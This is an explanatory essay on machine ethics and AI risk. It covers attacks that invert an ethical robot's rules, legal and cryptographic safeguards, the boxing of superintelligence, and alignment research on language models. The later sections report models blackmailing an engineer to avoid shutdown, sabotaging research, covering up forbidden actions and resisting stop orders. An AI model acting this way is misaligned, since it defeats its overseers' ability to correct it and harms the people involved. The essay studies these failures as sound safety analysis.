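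The argument is stronger for knowledge that only an ethical robot would need. Vanderelst and Winfield pointed out that to harm people effectively, one must know their weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions, and that ethical robots will eventually need a basic understanding of all four. A delivery robot in a care home has to know where a resident is walking, but it does not need to know what frightens her. The shell game did not test this, because the proxy human's only preference was for the correct button.

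Nearly every useful technology can do harm in the wrong hands, so the possibility of misuse alone is a weak argument against ethical robots in particular. Vanderelst and Winfield recognised this in 2018, but argued that an ethical robot is "uniquely vulnerable" because it concentrates its behaviour in a small number of rules. Hackers can attack any driverless car, they wrote, but turning one without explicit ethics into a weapon is far more challenging. This is plausible, but they did not test it by attacking an ordinary robot for comparison. Concentrating the rules also makes a robot easier to inspect. Dennis and colleagues could check the consequence engine because its rules were few and separate from the rest of the program, and an inspector could find a minus sign in one line much more easily than a harmful tendency spread through a whole controller.

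Some designs are also harder to invert than the Ethical Layer. The layer ranks actions, so reversing the ranking produces a robot that seeks out harm. A veto only blocks actions the controller proposes, so deleting it from a delivery robot might make the robot careless but would not make it try to knock people over. This protection depends on the controller. Arkin's simulated drone tried to attack every enemy it identified, so removing its veto would have been enough to make it seek out harm. The selection rule that Dennis and colleagues verified can be inverted by changing one symbol, which turns "least bad for people" into "worst for people". Rerunning their model checker would detect the change but could not prevent it.

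Research on language models suggests that a system with no separate line of code for its values is not necessarily safer. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of the retrained models also began to give hostile, deceptive or harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

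So a small intervention can change a system's behavior broadly even when nobody knows where its values are stored. The comparison with the shell game is loose, because Vanderelst and Winfield knew exactly what their minus sign would do, and the robot's formula applied it to every decision. The retrained language models misbehaved only some of the time, and in ways that their training examples did not contain. That makes them less reliable for someone who wants to cause a particular harm, but it also means that a developer could cause such a change by accident.

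### Locking the rules

In 2018 Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that a manufacturer might corrupt an ethical robot for profit, perhaps more subtly than in the shell game. They compared this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. They thought no technical measure could prevent such corruption, though published ethical standards and fear of exposure might discourage it.

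If a robot has adjustable ethics settings, a user or support engineer might choose harmful ones, deliberately or by mistake. Vanderelst and Winfield's solution was to fix the rules in the program, where neither could change them. They did not discuss the drawbacks. Adjustable settings could let the patient in the Andersons' example tell the robot that she would rather be alert than free of pain. Support engineers also could not correct the fixed rules if they turned out to be wrong.

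They considered hackers the most serious danger, and imagined an attacker changing the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars. One defence is to strongly encrypt the rules. Another is a secure server that checks whether a robot's rules are the approved ones. In Winfield's 2016 description, the server would send the robot a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which the robot would need to switch on its ethical functions.

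If the check fails, the 2016 version of the paper would disable the robot, while the 2018 version would disable only its ethics and let it keep running. Either choice can be dangerous. A car that shuts down on a motorway because it has lost its connection is a hazard. But if only the ethics shut down, an attacker can remove a robot's protection of people by blocking the signal, without changing the rules.

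A server also cannot judge whether the approved rules are good, so it offers no protection against a dishonest manufacturer that approves its own. In the shell game, the harmful change was in the line that combined the scores, which a server could miss if it checked only the list of rules and not the program that applies them. Vanderelst and Winfield thought these measures were feasible but unlikely to deter the most determined hackers, some of whom would steal the keys. In both versions, they concluded that engineering could not solve the problem and that regulation and legislation were necessary.

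Winfield and Vanderelst became more pessimistic between the two versions. In his 2016 post, Winfield wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that for driverless cars there might be no choice. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), he was "not so sure". The 2018 paper ends with serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, even under strong governance. The three experiments were the same, but the pair's assessment of attackers had changed. Their main evidence was that security researchers had already hacked cars.

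### Standards and laws since 2016

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote in 2018 that proposals for responsible robotics had not yet produced binding codes of conduct. They hoped that voluntary standards, such as the British standard BS 8611, would at least influence manufacturers. BSI published the first edition of BS 8611 in April 2016 and replaced it in March 2023. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, gives guidance on identifying ethical hazards throughout a robot's life cycle and on removing or reducing the risks they create. It is still a guide, so a manufacturer can ignore it without breaking the law.

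They also mentioned standards that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was drafting. The IEEE published several of these in 2021, including IEEE 7000, a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield led the group that drafted IEEE 7001. Transparency would help against the aggressive robot, since anyone who could read how it scored its actions would find the minus sign, but these standards are also voluntary.

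Binding rules have come mainly from the European Union, whose AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. This ban comes closest to covering the aggressive robot, although losing one shell game would probably not count as significant harm.

The Act's most detailed duties are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to August 2028 for AI in products. It also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to parts whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Ethical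 Layer that blocked a proxy human's way to a dangerous place would fit this definition. The layer in the shell game probably would not, because the recitals exclude AI intended solely to assist users.

For robots that count as machinery, the Omnibus moved most of these duties out of the AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should then need one assessment of a machine instead of two.

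The Machinery Regulation already contains rules that bear directly on the changed line of code. According to the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2023, they include:

| Kind of misuse | What the Machinery Regulation requires |
|---|---|
| A hacker alters the robot's program | Makers must protect safety-critical software from corruption, and control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks |
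| An operator changes a setting, or the robot changes one as it learns | The robot must not allow changes to its settings or rules that could create a hazard |
| Someone alters the software in secret | The robot must record evidence of any change, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years |

Where relevant, a robot that learns and acts with some autonomy must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why, so the justifications that the builders of ethical robots wanted are partly a legal duty. It must be possible to correct such a robot at any time to keep it safe, which would be hard to reconcile with Vanderelst and Winfield's proposal to keep support engineers away from its ethical rules.

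These rules protect health and safety, so a robot that cheated its owner out of money without endangering anyone would not break them. Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026) lists the products that the Machinery Regulation excludes, including laboratory machines built for temporary research use, weapons and other military machines, and motor vehicles, which have their own EU rules. The regulation therefore does not cover the Bristol robots, Arkin's drones or the hacked fleet of driverless cars, but it would normally cover a warehouse robot.

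The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and a 2006 directive remains in force until then. The rules do not bind manufacturers that sell only in England, where Winfield's laboratory is, but the Omnibus's changes to the regulation do apply in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers will have to meet the general requirements for software and control systems, but perhaps not those specific to AI. In the meantime, they may use technical standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, objected that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP was less critical, but agreed that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

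Ståhl and Romani gave the example of a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation will help a little, because autonomous machines will have to allow the recording of data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. But the data is only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so the regulation gives the driver no right to see it.

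## Arguments over whether ethical robots reduce AI risk

Encryption and safety law can make it harder to tamper with an ethical robot's rules, though Vanderelst and Winfield doubted that any technical protection would be enough. Other critics had more basic objections. They thought that machines should not make ethical decisions at all, or that the ethics that researchers had put into robots would fail in a much more capable machine. Some worried about superintelligence and others about ordinary robots in hospitals and homes, so an argument that succeeds against one kind of machine may not apply to the other.

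### Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the most direct attack. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he argued that people disagree about ethics, so no single code could satisfy everyone. He added that a machine only as moral as people would sometimes act immorally, and that nobody should accept this from a machine they had designed. He wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding" instead, and thought they should never be in a position to make a serious moral judgement about a person.

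Roman Yampolskiy explained the difference between safety engineering and machine ethics in *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from superintelligence. Safety engineers treat an AI system like any other product and ask whether it follows its formal specification. A drone that finds possible targets but waits for a person to decide whether to fire is still a tool, while one that decides whom to shoot is making an ethical decision.

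The Andersons had good answers for robots with narrow jobs. A medication robot needs only agreement about reminders and refusals, not a code that satisfies all of humanity, and they wanted to keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree. In the 2021 discussion, Anderson and colleagues said they aimed to build ethical agents that are not based on the "imperfect" patterns of human behaviour, and GenEth learned from verdicts about what a robot should do rather than from how people behave. In *Making Moral Machines*, a later defence of such machines, Formosa and Ryan added that there is broad, though not universal, agreement on the laws of war and the main principles of medical ethics.

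Obeying the law still requires ethical judgement, because under the laws that Arkin's ethical governor followed, somebody had to decide how many civilian deaths a target justified.

Yampolskiy's larger concern was a machine able to design its own successors. He challenged researchers to build a system whose safety mechanisms would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety for people to check. He acknowledged that some people thought this impossible, and that a single bug or hardware fault could void every guarantee. A proof also requires a definition of "safe", and for a machine that can do almost anything, people would disagree about the definition for the same reasons they disagree about ethics.

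Yampolskiy suggested keeping a very capable AI sealed off until somebody met the challenge, and asking it only "safe questions", which people could answer without it. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each of which would take three years to test, could ask the AI which to try first. A wrong answer would leave the scientist no worse off than a wrong guess, and a one-word answer leaves little room for hidden messages. People could get some use from the machine this way without trusting its values, but only on questions where its help is convenient rather than necessary.

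The 2013 chapter quoted with approval the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people need not care what robots want as long as robots and people obey a shared law. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a longer paper by Yampolskiy and Fox on the same theme, argued that this would fail with a superintelligence, which would have no reason to fear punishment, would need nothing people could offer in trade, and could get round any simple rule about its behaviour. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore asked for systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain". Working out what those values are is a problem in machine ethics. One of their complaints about the field was that it had considered only machines of roughly human intelligence or below.

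In the interview, Yampolskiy conceded that safety engineering can work only for AI that is not fully autonomous. He thought fully autonomous machines could never be safe and should not be built, though he expected people to build them anyway. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, regarded the two approaches as complementary. He thought safety engineering might be enough for limited machines, but fully autonomous ones would need to have the same goals as people. The ethical robots that had been built were limited machines, which Muehlhauser thought could probably do without ethics.

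### A genie that takes its instructions literally

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, asked what would happen if somebody did give a moral theory to a superintelligence. They imagined a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. It has enormous power and it follows its instructions literally, without common sense. They argued that a superintelligence might resemble this genie, and worked through several possible instructions:

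| Instruction | What a superintelligence might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one blissful experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people's brains so that they only want to lie on the ground |
| Pursue some other goal, within added rules | Delete the rules, or build new machines that lack them |

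They did not expect learning from examples to be safe either. In a much-repeated and possibly apocryphal story, the US army trained a neural network to detect tanks in photographs of a forest. It seemed to work until somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A machine trained on moral cases could make a similar mistake, and a superintelligence would create situations unlike any it had trained on.

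The argument assumes that the machine is too powerful for people to stop, that it pursues its instructions literally, and that any simple moral theory leaves out something people care about. The third assumption is the best supported, since philosophers have found serious counterexamples to every such theory. The other two are predictions about a kind of machine that did not exist.

Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they had not tested every theory. One that they left to their readers was Ross's prima facie duties, for which they cited the Andersons' work. GenEth's published medication rule is precise enough to try. Suppose a robot could also force the patient to take her medicine:

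| Action | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Notify the doctor | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Force her to take it | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Forcing her rather than leaving her alone gives the differences (2, 0, −3). These satisfy the rule's clause on harm, which has no condition about autonomy, and the reverse comparison satisfies no clause, so force is preferable under the rule. Forcing her rather than notifying the doctor gives (0, 0, −1), which satisfies the clause with three conditions. The reverse, (0, 0, 1), also satisfies that clause, so the two actions rank equally and a robot could choose either.

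This is a little unfair to GenEth, which learned the rule only for deciding whether to notify and could revise it if an ethicist supplied a case where force is wrong. But the real robot was safe mainly because it could not force anyone. A machine that takes its instructions literally can still do harm without great power, but on a scale that people can usually notice and correct. The argument is therefore about loss of control and has little bearing on whether a reminder robot in a care home is a good idea.

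Muehlhauser and Helm did not reject machine ethics. They thought the most promising method was to give a superintelligence the values people would have if they knew more, reasoned better and had more of the desires they wish they had. They also listed problems with this, including whose values to use, how to calculate them, and whether different people's values would converge.

### What ethics cannot guarantee

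In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) accepted that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that it could not guarantee good behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Better engineering can loosen the limits on computation, but the other two obstacles are harder to remove.

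The robots in Bristol and Hartford illustrate all three. Ethicists disagree about some cases a medication robot might face. The e-puck had time to simulate only a limited number of actions. A robot that predicts people's movements by assuming they move in straight lines will be wrong whenever somebody turns round.

One reply is that nobody can guarantee good behaviour from people either, so anyone deciding whether to use an ethical robot should compare it with the same robot without the ethical component, or with the person who would otherwise do the job. This argument is persuasive for a machine whose mistakes are small and separate. It is much less persuasive for a superintelligence, where one mistake could be irreversible. The lack of a guarantee therefore matters far more for loss of control than for accidents.

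Brundage also argued that solving the technical problems of machine ethics would not be enough to ensure good results for society. For example, a care home might buy robots that make excellent decisions about medicine and then dismiss the nurses whom the residents liked talking to. The residents would lose that company even though the robots' rules worked correctly. Builders of ethical robots could accept this point, and Winfield's work on standards and the EPSRC Principles suggests that he did.

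### Whether ordinary robots need ethics

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins of Delft University of Technology were concerned with ordinary robots. In their 2018 paper, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they examined the usual reasons for building robots that reason about morality and found all of them inadequate.

One reason given for building ethical robots is that robots will inevitably work in places where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. The program Corti analyzes emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller may be describing a heart attack, but the operator makes the decisions. Similarly, nobody expects a therapy dog to reason about ethics, even though it works with frail people.

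Another reason given for building ethical robots is that moral reasoning will prevent injuries. Designers already prevent injuries in other ways, such as putting sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers, or restricting where people use a machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that if the aim is safety, researchers should call the result a safe robot. The word "moral" could deceive users into thinking the robot cares about them.

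Machine ethicists also say that complex robots will meet situations their designers did not foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins again preferred to restrict the settings in which robots operate. Google's AlphaGo made moves its designers could not predict, but this harmed nobody because it only played Go. They also thought it inconsistent to argue both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make the public trust them.

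Their example about preventing misuse is less convincing. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. This shows how badly a machine can go wrong when it overrules a person. But the car follows a fixed rule and cannot consider why she wants to leave, so the example supports giving the car more moral reasoning at least as much as it supports giving it less.

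The call for safe robots is a stronger objection to Winfield's work, because his robot considers only physical harm. But his robot still differs from a lift door, whose sensor stops the door itself from hurting people. The robot at the hole deliberately causes a small injury to prevent a larger one that it had no part in, and somebody had to decide that this was acceptable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that it would be better to put a fence round the hole. They would be right where there is one known hole, but nobody can fence off every danger in a city street.

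The medication robot is harder to replace with a safety feature. When a patient refuses a drug, the robot must choose whether to email the doctor, and either choice sacrifices something the patient may value. Its designers can decide in advance or give the robot a way to weigh the two options in each case.

Formosa and Ryan thought the real dispute was over explicit ethical agents, machines that handle moral questions themselves. Nobody objects to what Moor called implicit ethical agents, machines with safe behaviour built in, and they read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as wanting only those. Formosa and Ryan defended explicit agents, and distinguished machines that handle moral questions in one area from general-purpose machines that could do so almost anywhere. They thought engineers could probably already build a crude example of the narrower kind, such as a car that, when a crash is unavoidable,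 counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest. Whether anyone should build that car was a separate question. They concluded that there were strong reasons to develop moral machines responsibly and use them in certain contexts.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since the critics also wanted to restrict the contexts in which robots are used. They still disagree about places such as homes and roads, which may be too unpredictable for designers to decide every response in advance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed a moratorium on selling robots that are said to reason ethically, but not on studying them, so it would not have stopped any of the experiments in Bristol.

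Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists and commentators that included Winfield, replied jointly to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They did not all accept the reasons that the pair had criticized, but they agreed that the scientific study of such machines was valuable. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* also found good initial reasons to pursue the field, including the chance of improving people's own ethics, but warned that the risks had to be considered too.

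Winfield argued more practically that a robot does not have to be a full moral agent to be useful, and that one with a minimal rule may hurt fewer people than one with none. None of the arguments so far refutes this claim, and trials can test it.

### From a few listed actions to general AI

A successful laboratory trial provides little evidence about general AI, partly because of what the experimenters leave out. The robot at the hole has four actions, and bumping into the woman is the best of them. If it could also cover the hole, it would choose that under the same rule, and everyone would be better off. But if it could lock her in a room where nothing can fall on her and she can't fall into anything, her danger score would also be 0, because the score does not include imprisonment. Under the rule, locking her up would be as good for her as covering the hole.

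A serious fault in a rule can therefore go unnoticed when a machine can take only a few actions. A more capable machine has better ways to help, but also more ways to satisfy the rule while doing something terrible. This supports the doubt Russell and colleagues expressed in 2015 that written preferences would suit powerful machines that act across many domains.

Laboratory failures are equally poor evidence that general AI could never behave ethically. The e-puck dithered because it had no memory of its previous choice. A programmer could correct that fault, and a more capable system might not have it. Formosa and Ryan made a similar point about the difficulty of programming ethics, noting that machines learned to play Go even though nobody can write down everything an expert player knows.

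Greater capability should help with some of the problems in these experiments and could make others worse:

| Problem | Where it appeared | Likely effect of a more capable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people and dangers | Arkin's governor relied on facts supplied by the simulation | Helps |
| Predicting what people will do | The Ethical Layer assumed that people walk straight to their goals | Helps |
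| Describing a situation in moral terms | GenEth needed a person to supply the scores | Helps |
| A rule that leaves out something important | GenEth's harm clause ignores autonomy | May make it worse, since the machine has more ways to exploit the gap |
| Accepting an order to stop | The Tufts robot may refuse if stopping seems unsafe | May make it worse, since the machine has more ways to resist |

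The problems that should get easier are mostly about knowledge, while the others concern what the machine aims at and whether people can correct it. Yampolskiy and Fox made a similar distinction when they discussed tests of whether a machine can give the same moral answers as people. Such a test measures how well the machine predicts people's answers, not whether it is motivated to act on them. This was not a concern with GenEth's agreement with five ethicists, because the robot had no other aims, but a general AI might have some.

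### Ethical training in language models

Language models provide some evidence that was missing in 2012, because they can handle moral questions in ordinary language and people now let them act as well as talk. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, not to do this, measuring how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

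| Extra training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI does not misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising because the user had the dilemma in those conversations and the AI only gave advice, yet the model behaved better when it had to act in a dilemma of its own. It also did better on a broader set of automated tests than models trained on dilemmas like those in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor Opus 4.5.

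These findings bear most directly on Muehlhauser and Helm's claim about learning from examples. Models trained on near-copies of the test scored better on it but improved little elsewhere, which is something like the tank story. Training on advice shows that this mistake is not inevitable. The results also count against the assumption that a machine must take its instructions literally, since the advice contained no formal definition of blackmail or harm. But Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a machine that maximises a formula, which these models do not obviously do, and none of the models had the power of their genie.

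Ethical reasoning alone was not enough. In one transcript from before the training, the model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and then argued that its goal was too important to let anyone shut it down. An explicit ethical agent that weighs consequences can conclude that a crime is justified if it gives its own goal enough weight.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Afterwards, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The researchers took this as a sign that a model knew Claude's values but had not fully adopted its character. This supports Yampolskiy and Fox's distinction between predicting moral answers and being motivated by them, though a model's report about its own beliefs is weak evidence of its motives.

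None of this meets Yampolskiy's demand for proof. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that a score of 0% on their tests did not guarantee safety, and that they could not rule out situations in which a model would take catastrophic action. It also does not answer his objection that no ethical code can satisfy everyone, because Anthropic wrote the constitution and the experiments did not test whether other people would have written the same one.

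Some training methods have also transferred to larger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on tests that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is useful evidence that an improvement can last through some increase in model size, but a superintelligence would differ from the models in the study by much more than size. The study also covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

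Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was making a general judgement in an article about research plans, whereas Kutasov and colleagues reported controlled comparisons. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, after more capable models had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible if some kinds of training carry over to new situations and many do not. Together, they make it risky to assume that a model which behaves well in familiar situations will do so in new ones.

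Lindsey also reported that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. People are then less likely to notice a bad principle before it does harm.

Researchers who are satisfied with today's models can still share the older worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

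### Ethics or control

Yampolskiy wanted machines to remain tools, and some companies now state a similar aim. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very capable systems that stay within limits and tend to specialise in one domain. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would accept less than maximum capability to keep humans in control. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of the company's aims but not of its models' behaviour.

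The draft assumes that people may give a machine the wrong values and need to be able to correct it. The evidence that training carries over unreliably strengthens this assumption. A machine that puts its own ethics first will resist correction exactly when its ethics are wrong, because it will judge the correction harmful.

Control can also fail to protect people, depending on who has it. The aggressive robot in the shell game did what its programmers wanted, and a model that obeyed every instruction would help a swindler as readily as a nurse. Ethics can protect people from whoever gives the orders, but control is still useful in case the machine's ethics are mistaken.

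A designer can partly combine ethical refusal with human control by letting a robot refuse orders to act but not orders to stop. The robot at the hole would then have to let the woman fall if someone told it to stop on its way to her. For a small robot, it is hard to say whether obeying or refusing such orders would cause more accidents. Obeying is much easier to defend for a machine that people might never get another chance to correct, because wrongly refusing to stop could be a permanent mistake, while stopping wrongly would prevent one rescue.

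Kutasov and colleagues' experiments do not separate the two aims. To produce their best examples of an AI reasoning about its own dilemma, they instructed a model to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The advice conversations also involved users tempted to get around oversight. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from teaching the model to defer to people, and the results can't show how much.
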